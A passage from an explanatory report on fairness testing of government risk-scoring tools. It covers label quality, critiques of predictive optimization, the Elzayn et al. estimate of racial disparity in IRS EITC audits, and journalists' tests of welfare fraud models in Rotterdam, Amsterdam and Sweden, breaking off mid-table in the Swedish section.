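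Suppose an agency has 100 closed cases marked "fraud". In 30 of them the claimant lied, in 40 the claimant made a mistake, and in 30 the claimant never replied. A tool trained on such cases flags 1,000 people, and staff record fraud in 600 of them, so the agency reports a precision of 60%. If 30% of those 600 people lied, as in the earlier cases, that is 180 people, and the precision for deliberate fraud is only 18%. The tool will also have learned to flag people who are less likely to answer letters, such as those who have recently moved.

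Random audits can't fix this problem if the agency conducts them by mail and counts a failure to respond as a violation, because it will then overestimate the base rate too. Michigan counted non-responses this way in its automated fraud findings, as did the IRS in its mail audits.

An agency can test its labels by having two experienced examiners independently classify the same random sample of closed files, without seeing the score or the original finding. If the examiners often disagree, the label is too vague to train a model on. Even if they agree, the label may be wrong, because both examiners may share the same misconception.

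Another check is to compare the label with something the agency does not record itself. Coston and colleagues describe a test of Allegheny County's child welfare tool, which was trained to predict whether officials would remove a child from home. Children with higher scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury. This is better evidence than a match with another decision by the same officials would be, though an injury is not always a sign of abuse.

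Coston and colleagues want agencies to ask such questions before they build anything. Officials would first write down what they would ask an all-knowing oracle, then compare that question with what their data contain. For a benefits agency, the oracle question might be "Did this person knowingly take money they were not owed?", while the data might record only that a case ended with an overpayment. Officials would then have to identify the people for whom the two are most likely to differ, such as those with irregular wages. The proposal is a sketch with hypothetical answers about child welfare, and Coston and colleagues did not test whether it leads agencies to abandon bad tools.

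### The case against predicting at all

Some critics think better testing would not be enough. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a category of systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision on it. They found 47 examples and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child welfare. They identified seven problems:

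- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, in which case tutoring won't help.
- The recorded outcome is a poor substitute for what the agency cares about, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The training data differ from the cases the tool will face.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with 137 that predicts reoffending.
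- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical adjustments do not remove the causes.
- A proper system for appeals costs so much that it cancels out the promised savings.
- People change their behavior to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found direct or circumstantial evidence of all seven problems in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should therefore have to show that a tool avoids these problems before anyone uses it. They offer 27 questions to help with this. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they replace that phrase with the claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

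None of the eight cases is a tax audit or benefit fraud tool, and the definition does not quite fit one, because any error on a tax return already exists when the IRS scores it, while a defendant's next crime has not yet happened. Predicting an audit result may still be difficult, but an examiner can check the prediction within months, and the audit does not change whether the original return was correct. The objections about substitute outcomes, unrepresentative data and expensive appeals still apply fully to audit tools. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch benefit affair as an example of what happens when people cannot contest a decision.

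Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives reasons to doubt that human judgment would do better. He cites an analysis of 136 comparisons between formulas and human experts, in which formulas were clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. But he also thinks such comparisons are biased toward formulas, because when only the average result is scored, the method designed to produce the best average will win almost by definition. A person may notice an exception that a formula would miss, such as a regular moviegoer who has just broken a leg, and still do worse on average. An agency that judges its tools by total yield is also scoring only the aggregate result, and people with unusual but honest tax returns may be harmed as a result.

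Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticize Wang and colleagues on the ground that accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how someone uses power and don't settle who is entitled to it. Being much better than a friend at managing money doesn't entitle you to manage the friend's. Wang and colleagues had said that meeting these standards was necessary but not sufficient, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The criticism is stronger against a private vendor that decides what counts as risky, since nobody gave it that authority, than against a tax agency, which usually already has legal authority to audit people.

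Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, later joined Coston and many others in a more practical proposal, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They want agencies to judge a tool by its effects on decisions and people's lives, compared with what the agency would otherwise have done. They cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising program raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. They also cite a widely used hospital tool that missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while producing alerts for 18% of all patients.

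Wang and colleagues are most persuasive about who should bear the burden of proof. An agency holds the scores and case files and can order random audits, while critics can't test the tool without the agency's help. Their claim that technical changes can't fix the problems is weaker for audits. Random audits directly address unrepresentative data, and one of the alternatives Wang and colleagues suggest, a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, has much in common with Adaptive Bin Sampling.

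### What an outsider needs

An auditor, court or journalist who wants to test a tool needs different material for different questions.

| Question | Code | Scores for everyone | Results of flagged cases | Results of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the calculation follow the law? | Yes | | | |
| Which inputs raised a person's score? | Yes | | | |
| Does the tool flag one group more often? | | Yes | | |
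| What is the precision? | | | Yes | |
| What is the base rate? | | | | Yes |
| What is the recall? | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the tool flag honest people in one group more often? | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the code, an outsider can discover that a tool flags one group twice as often as another but may be unable to tell which input is responsible. A clear description can replace the code if the tool applies a fixed rule. To examine a machine-learning tool, the outsider needs the trained model as well as the code, because the code used for training does not contain the resulting formula.

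Comparing groups requires scores for everyone, not only for the people flagged. If 60% of flagged claimants are women, that could be a large disparity or none, depending on what share of all claimants are women. An outsider with everyone's scores can measure the disparity, but can't tell whether the flags were correct without the results.

Unlike the other items, the random sample may not exist. Even if an agency hands over its code, scores and results, an auditor cannot calculate the tool's recall if nobody has checked the unflagged cases. An information request cannot produce the missing data, but an order to carry out random checks could.

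To test the labels, the outsider also needs some of the case files, with names removed. A spreadsheet entry of "fraud: yes" doesn't show whether the claimant forged a payslip or never received the agency's letter.

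## Measuring racial disparity when race is not recorded: US tax audits

Even with everyone's scores, an outsider can't compare two groups without knowing who belongs to each. The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so no one could tell from its records alone whether it audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the difference in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They had about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They also had the results of nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014, the same ones that Black and colleagues used to compare audit models.

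### Estimating race from a name and an address

The team first estimated the probability, *b*, that each filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood, using Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Mortgage applications showed how common each first name was among people of each race, and census data did the same for surnames. The neighborhoods were census block groups, which typically contain 600 to 3,000 people.

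The method starts from the share of the population that is Black and adjusts it for each clue:

*b* / (1 − *b*) = (share Black / share not Black) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃,

where each *r* is how many times more common the first name, surname or neighborhood is among Black people than among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black. A filer has a first name that is three times as common among Black people, a surname that is twice as common, and an address in a block group where Black people are four times as likely to live. The right-hand side is (0.12 / 0.88) × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3, which makes *b* about 77%.

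Multiplying the clues assumes that they are independent among people of the same race. That is probably false, as Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge, since relatives with the same surname often live near each other. They therefore tested the resulting probabilities on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. The probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, though they may have been too low for people on low incomes who claimed a tax credit for workers.

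The estimated probability of being Black was 90% or more for only 4.4% of taxpayers and 10% or less for 77%. Many Black taxpayers therefore fell between these levels, and labeling everyone above 50% as Black would have misclassified many people.

### Two estimates with the truth between them

The team instead kept the probabilities and used them in two ways. The weighted estimate counts each return partly as Black and partly as non-Black. If *Yᵢ* is 1 when the IRS audited return *i* and 0 when it did not, then

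weighted estimate = Σ*bᵢYᵢ* / Σ*bᵢ* − Σ(1 − *bᵢ*)*Yᵢ* / Σ(1 − *bᵢ*).

The slope estimate fits a straight line to show how audit rates rise with *b*, and takes the difference between the ends of the line, where *b* is 0 and where it is 1:

slope estimate = Σ(*Yᵢ* − *Ȳ*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)²,

where *Ȳ* and *b̄* are averages.

Suppose the IRS audits 20 of 1,000 returns with *b* = 0.8 (2%) and 8 of 1,000 returns with *b* = 0.2 (0.8%). The weighted audit rate is (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8) / 1,000, or 1.76%, for Black taxpayers and (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 8) / 1,000, or 1.04%, for everyone else. The weighted estimate of the gap is therefore 0.72 percentage points. The slope estimate is (2.0 − 0.8) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 2.0 percentage points.

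The estimates differ because they fill in the missing information differently. The table shows one set of facts that would produce exactly these audit rates.

| | Black taxpayers audited | Non-Black taxpayers audited |
|---|---|---|
| Returns with *b* = 0.8 | 18 of 800 (2.25%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%) |
| Returns with *b* = 0.2 | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 5 of 800 (0.6%) |
| All returns | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 7 of 1,000 (0.7%) |

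The true gap here is 1.4 points. The weighted estimate is too low because it assumes that Black and non-Black people with the same *b* face the same audit rate, but in each row of the table the IRS audits Black people at a higher rate. The slope estimate is too high because it assumes that people of the same race face the same audit rate whatever their *b*, but in each column the IRS audits people with the higher *b* at a higher rate.

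Elzayn and colleagues proved that this works in general. If *D* is the true gap and *B* is 1 for Black taxpayers and 0 for others, then in a large enough sample

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*), and

slope estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*).

The first covariance measures whether the IRS audits Black people more than others with the same *b*. The second measures whether it audits people with a higher *b* more than others of the same race. In the example, the two corrections are 0.68 and 0.60 points, so a true disparity of 1.4 points produces estimates of 0.72 and 2.0. If the covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the two estimates, and the slope estimate is the higher one when both are positive and the lower one when both are negative. If the covariances have opposite signs, both estimates can be too high or both too low.

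There was reason to expect both covariances to be positive. Black households have lower marriage rates, and unmarried people who claim children may be more likely to be audited, so a name and address would not capture all of the difference between Black and non-Black filers. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more. Both covariances were positive in the North Carolina data, where the team knew people's race. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, although the match was much poorer.

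### Who the IRS audited

The IRS audited about 0.53% of all returns. According to the weighted estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Elzayn and colleagues concluded from both estimates that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which the government pays to low earners even if they owe no income tax. In 2014 the credit was worth up to $6,143 for a worker with three or more children and up to $496 for a worker with none, so the amount paid depends heavily on who may claim a child.

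| | Returns | Share audited | Gap, weighted estimate | Gap, slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 148 million | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| EITC claimants | 28 million | 1.44% | 1.96 points | 2.90 points |
| Everyone else | 120 million | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

For people who did not claim the credit, the team could not confirm that the second covariance was positive, so 0.18 may not be an upper limit.

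In the study's main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the overall gap comes from racial differences in audit rates among EITC claimants. Only 20% to 21% is explained by the usual account before the study, that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits EITC claimants heavily. Jacob Goldin, who jointly supervised the study, called this surprising, according to Thomson Reuters' *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*. The split depends on the method, and other reasonable breakdowns attribute between 32% and 83% of the gap to differences among claimants.

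Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. The IRS audited Black and non-Black taxpayers in person at roughly similar rates. Among unmarried men who claimed the EITC and had dependents, the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for others.

### How the Dependent Database picks returns

The IRS chose about three quarters of its EITC audits with a system called the Dependent Database, which accounts for 78.5% of the racial gap among claimants. It has been in use since 2001. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes how it selects returns:

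1. A computer compares each return with outside records. The two main sources are a federal registry of child custody and support orders, and Kidlink, a Social Security database that links children to their birth parents.
2. It applies a set of rules and flags returns that look wrong, for example because the records contradict a claim that a child is the taxpayer's dependent.
3. A scoring model estimates how likely an audit is to change each flagged return. The model that the IRS used from 2009 until 2024 had 44 rules that predicted a change, each with a value for how reliable it was.
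4. The computer ranks the returns by score, and the IRS audits them from the top until it reaches its planned number.

No employee reviews the choice. The IRS then writes to the taxpayer, and in about two thirds of EITC audits it holds the refund until the audit ends.

The system does not use race or address, so Elzayn and colleagues are confident that the IRS did not treat people with identical returns differently because of their race. But its inputs can work less well for some groups. The researchers found that birth records were much more likely to lack the father's identity when a Black taxpayer had claimed the child. If a father is missing from the record, the system may classify him as having no right to claim his own child. Kidlink also lists only parents, so it can't directly confirm that a child belongs with a grandmother or an aunt, though both may be eligible to claim the child.

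GAO found other weaknesses. Some risk scores differed between men and women and had not changed since 2001. The scoring model could also give a return a lower score than another that had triggered fewer of the same rules, because additional rules that predict weakly can lower an average. An IRS assessment that GAO received in 2011 had found the custody registry too unreliable to justify correcting returns without an audit, but the IRS still used it to choose which refunds to hold for audit. IRS officials argued that the registry was a strong sign of risk, though not proof.

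The IRS judged the system mainly by how few audits ended with no change, and it counted audits in which the taxpayer did not reply as changes. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the system's audits closed for lack of a reply. The agency's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research had not indicated that many nonrespondents were eligible for the credit. They also said that counting nonrespondents overstated noncompliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others.

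### Overclaimed credits or total unpaid tax

The IRS uses the Dependent Database to find people who claim credits they are not entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues examined who would be audited if it were used to find any kind of unpaid tax. They used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate four ways of selecting claimants, each choosing the same share that the IRS audits. Two ranked claimants by what they actually owed, and two by a random forest's predictions.

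| How the IRS chooses | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the disparity because Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different mistakes. By the weighted estimate, auditors found a wrongly claimed dependent on 26.6% of returns from Black claimants and 16.3% of the rest. This may be partly because an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even one they live with and support, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. But the people who owe the most are self-employed and hide so much business income that they seem poor enough for the credit,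 and they are disproportionately non-Black.

Suppose one claimant wrongly receives $4,000 of credit for a nephew who lived elsewhere, and another hides $70,000 of business income, avoiding $15,000 in tax and wrongly receiving $1,000 of credit. A system that looks for overclaimed credits would pick the first claimant, while one that looks for unpaid tax would pick the second, who cost the government four times as much. The credit has a maximum value, but there is no limit to how much income someone can hide.

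The IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret, so the simulation can't prove that the target caused the real disparity. But government documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people ineligible for credits, and the team's model with that target produced nearly the same gap as actual practice. This is strong evidence that the target is an important cause.

Even if the IRS could perfectly identify the largest overclaims and audited those, its audit rate would be 1.08 percentage points higher for Black claimants than for other claimants. The actual gap was 1.96 points. Elzayn and colleagues think that prediction errors, including those caused by missing data on fathers, may account for some of the difference.

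Black claimants overclaim more credits on average, which explains part of the gap. Defending the gap on that basis assumes that a dollar of overclaimed credit deserves more attention than a dollar of hidden income. The emphasis on the EITC dates to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted more enforcement to protect the credit's funding from House Republicans. Federal law still requires the IRS to measure improper payments of the credit, but according to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the agency to prioritize overclaimed credits over other noncompliance.

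### Imputed race, old returns and expensive audits

The most obvious objection is that nobody in the national data had stated their race. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), Kallus, Mao and Zhou show that it is generally impossible to determine a disparity exactly from substitutes for race, such as names, so they calculate the full range of values consistent with the data. Elzayn and colleagues concede that in their own case this range would be too wide to show which group the IRS audited more. They narrowed it by assuming that both covariances are positive, so the reliability of their result depends on the voter records that support this assumption.

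The results barely changed when the team excluded filers without a usable name or address, used a method that relaxes the independence assumption, corrected the probabilities with the North Carolina data, or used neighborhoods alone. They also cite separate research that found a disparity among residents of certain subsidized apartments, whose race was recorded.

Other studies suggest that imputation hides disparities more often than it creates them. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023) found in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that standard methods generally understate disparities. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) compared BIFSG with recorded race in tax data and found that it overstates the probability that non-White people are White. These findings call for caution about the exact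 size of the gap but give little reason to doubt that it existed.

The age of the data is a more serious limitation. The main results concern returns for 2014, and although the team found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, all of these years predate the changes the IRS has made since. The study is good evidence of a disparity that lasted for most of a decade, but it doesn't show how large the disparity is now.

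Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the agency switched its target to total unpaid tax, the share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Based on those averages, the cost per audit would rise from about $33 to $345.

Elzayn and colleagues reply that the IRS would gain far more than it spent. Returns chosen by predicted credits understated tax by an average of $5,952, and those chosen by predicted total tax by $10,164, a difference of about $4,200 per audit. These figures come from random audits, which are more thorough than ordinary ones, so the real gain would probably be smaller, but it would have to shrink by more than 90% to disappear. The pattern was similar when the team considered cost in choosing whom to audit.

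An agency with a fixed number of examiners can't do ten times as much work, and the team accepts that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns, at least at first. They also tested what would happen if the IRS kept the same share of audits for returns with substantial business income. The total-tax target then selected more Black claimants than before, but the disparity stayed below its actual level.

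### What the IRS changed

An early version of the study came out in January 2023, and in May the IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity. That June, Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher who had worked on the study, presented follow-up research. Its findings listed biased algorithms and unscrupulous tax preparers among the causes, according to The Tax Adviser's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that differences in who used a preparer explained much of the gap, though a few dishonest preparers could still contribute to it in some places.

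In September 2023 the IRS promised to substantially reduce audits of the EITC and some similar credits. The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

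Reducing the number of audits means fewer Black families have their refunds frozen, but it does not necessarily make the selection of claimants fairer. If the IRS had halved the 2014 audit rates for both groups, to 1.50% and 0.52%, the gap would have fallen to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

In 2024, the IRS also replaced the old scoring model with one that uses machine learning but still works within the Dependent Database. In a trial, the new model produced fewer audits that ended with no change, but GAO noted that it selected many people who did not respond or whose replies were insufficient. Since Black taxpayers reply less often, the new model may have kept some of the old bias.

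TIGTA described two further pilots in May 2025. The first is a machine learning model that would be tested against the Dependent Database at finding people who are ineligible for credits. The IRS expected to start it in fiscal 2025 and to have results about a year later. If Elzayn and colleagues are right that the disparity comes partly from targeting overclaimed credits, a better way to find those credits would reduce errors but leave part of the disparity in place.

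The second pilot, which began in August 2024, comes closer to what they recommended. It selects returns for mail audits of business expenses, and the IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025. But it covers only claimed expenses, which are easier to check by mail than unreported income, so a disappointing result would not show that looking for total unpaid tax fails.

The inspector general's main criticism was that the IRS had no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Officials said that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, but had not worked out how to measure this. Elzayn and colleagues had already measured it by combining random audits with ordinary ones to compare claimants who had understated their tax by similar amounts. They found that the IRS audited Black claimants more at every level of understatement. The IRS could repeat that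 comparison each year. It agreed to monitor the demographics of the people it selects for audit annually.

### Whether the monitoring survived

The IRS does not appear to have published results from either pilot, or any annual figures on race. In July 2026 GAO's website still listed all six of its recommendations as open, and the latest IRS update on any of them was from January 2025. The agency then expected to check the reliability of its two outside databases by July 2025 and to finish an analysis of demographic differences in audit selection by September 2025. It may have done some of this work without publishing it, or without GAO updating the page.

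Staff cuts make that less likely. GAO reported in March 2026 that the research unit that estimates taxpayers' race for the IRS had lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about 10% of its staff, between January and May 2025, and that the agency had moved many of its remaining AI specialists to other work. One official there said the IRS might never use a model it had built to prioritize returns for audit, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. GAO did not say whether this was one of the EITC pilots, or whether the race analysis had continued.

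The IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Fewer audits make any remaining disparity harder to measure within small groups.

### What only insiders could do

If the IRS has stopped measuring the disparity, outsiders can't easily measure it themselves. Before the study, they had only indirect evidence. A 2019 analysis found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black, and the inspector general reported in 2021 that EITC audits were disproportionately common in five southern states. But a county's audit rate doesn't show whether the IRS audits Black residents more than their neighbors, or whether the two groups claim different credits.

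Elzayn and colleagues could go further because Hertz worked at the IRS and Robin Fisher, another member of the team, worked at the Treasury. Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and addresses and gave the other researchers anonymized results. The IRS also told members of the team how it selects returns, and the random audits came from its own program. In exchange, the researchers could not publish details that might help people avoid an audit, and the Treasury checked the paper for confidential information before release.

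The method for combining the two estimates is public, and any agency with names, addresses and outcomes could use it. Asking people their race would be simpler, but Daniel Ho, who supervised the study with Goldin, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the question voluntary. The government could also link tax returns to the race people reported in the census, though confidentiality laws restrict this. GAO recommended in 2022 that Congress consider changing those laws, but by March 2024 Congress had not acted.

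## What tests of European welfare models found

The researchers who measured racial disparity in US tax audits had colleagues inside the government and access to its records. Journalists and campaigners ran most tests of European welfare models, and the comparisons they could make depended on what agencies would release.

### Three ways to compare groups

An investigator who wants to know whether a tool treats two groups equally can compare:

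- the flag rate, which is the share of each group that the tool flags
- the precision, which is the share of flags on each group that are correct
- the false positive rate, which is the share of each group's compliant members whom the tool flags.

A tool can look fair on one of these measures and unfair on the others. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, with 200 violators in A and 100 in B. The table shows three tools that catch half the violators in each group (100 in A and 50 in B). They differ only in how many compliant people they flag.

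| Tool | Group | Compliant people flagged | Flag rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | A | 100 | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| | B | 50 | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Equal false positive rates | A | 80 | 18% | 56% | 10% |
| | B | 90 | 14% | 36% | 10% |
| Equal flag rates | A | 50 | 15% | 67% | 6.3% |
| | B | 100 | 15% | 33% | 11.1% |

Each tool is equal on one measure and unequal on the other two. The reason is arithmetic:

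false positive rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision.

If an imperfect tool has the same precision and recall in both groups, its false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher violation rate. An agency could equalize precision and false positive rates, but only by catching a larger share of the violators in one group than in the other. If the violation rates are the same, a tool can be equal on all three measures.

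The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk, and the company that made COMPAS rejected that way of measuring bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has tested welfare models in several European countries. According to its *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, governments often prefer to measure how reliable a tool's predictions are, while civil rights groups often prefer to measure who bears the burden of investigations.

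### Rotterdam: running the model

Rotterdam gave outsiders the most complete access. Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city used a machine learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. Each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 with the highest scores. The investigations ranged from checks of bank statements to home visits.

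Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and a list of its 315 inputs. The city refused to release the training data, but it accidentally left real records, without names or postcodes, in the code of a file of charts it sent them.

The model combined 500 decision trees. Its inputs included age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Its training label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.

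The journalists first compared the scores of groups of real people in the training data, such as parents and non-parents. They then made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, for example by listing everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This second test shows whether the characteristic itself changes a person's score.

The two tests could produce quite different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the excess came from other characteristics that parents often share. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics had partly hidden the penalty for being a woman.

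About 20 inputs concerned language. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, people were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as when everyone had good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. In another test, the journalists gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother and then those of a single Dutch man. The migrant mothers were more than five times as likely to be flagged as the single Dutch men, although some of the resulting profiles, such as people over 60 with young children, would be rare in real life.

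Age had the largest effect on the scores, and younger people scored higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had very little evidence for rating young adults as more suspicious.

All these results are flag rates. The journalists did not have investigation outcomes, so they could not compare precision or false positive rates, or tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

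The city had found that the model performed 50% better overall than random selection. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken some rule, so about 32% of the people the model flagged would have broken one, and roughly two thirds would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is harsher than the city's figure warrants, but a model with 315 inputs about people's private lives should do much better to justify using them.

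Rotterdam accepted the findings as valid and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. The city agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It said no such model could be completely free of bias. Its code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

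### Amsterdam: a model meant to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and picked out those that deserved an investigation, a job that caseworkers normally did. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed so that people can see how each input affects the score. Amsterdam released the code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports requested them for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself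 and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

These are the figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

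Compared with Dutch applicants, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged correctly when they were flagged, but also much more likely to be investigated when they had done nothing to warrant it. Both are possible because the base rates differed, with the figures implying that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others warranted investigation. These percentages shouldn't be read as rates for applicants in general, because caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

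The city chose to equalize the last row of the table. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so every group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected precision as a standard, considering it too narrowly tied to the model's efficiency.

In a trial that used applications from 2021 and 2022 and had no consequences for the applicants, the original model did badly by this standard. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities.

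Data scientists then reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 warranted investigation, and 100 Western applicants, of whom 45 did. The combined rate is 52.5%. The analysts can count each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as 1.17 cases, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 52.5%, so the model is less likely to assign higher risk to traits associated with a non-Western nationality.

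It almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data, and the city found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding cases that warranted investigation. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

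Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, which made suspicious applications look far more common than they were. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that. Nobody has given a convincing explanation for the reversed bias, though some of it may be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, the gap would also be 22%, and random variation could easily produce a difference of that size.

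Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project manager wanted another year of testing. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the decision and gives the city's estimate of the cost, about €535,000.

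Amsterdam's committee of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the model since 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. The city promised a report on bias in its human process but has postponed it several times.

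Both criticisms are fair, but the city did well to test the model on a small scale and stop when it failed. It has been less candid in its public record. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. The city last edited the entry in September 2025.

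### Sweden: outcomes without a model

In Sweden, journalists had the results of investigations but not the model. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select people for checks on a benefit for parents who stay home with sick children. It refused to release the code or the inputs, or to say how many people the model had flagged. As an experiment, the journalists asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it also refused that request.

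The data came from the agency's supervisory body, which had used them for a critical report in 2018. They covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate base rates, and so to make all three comparisons.

| Comparison | Flag rate | False positive rate | Precision |
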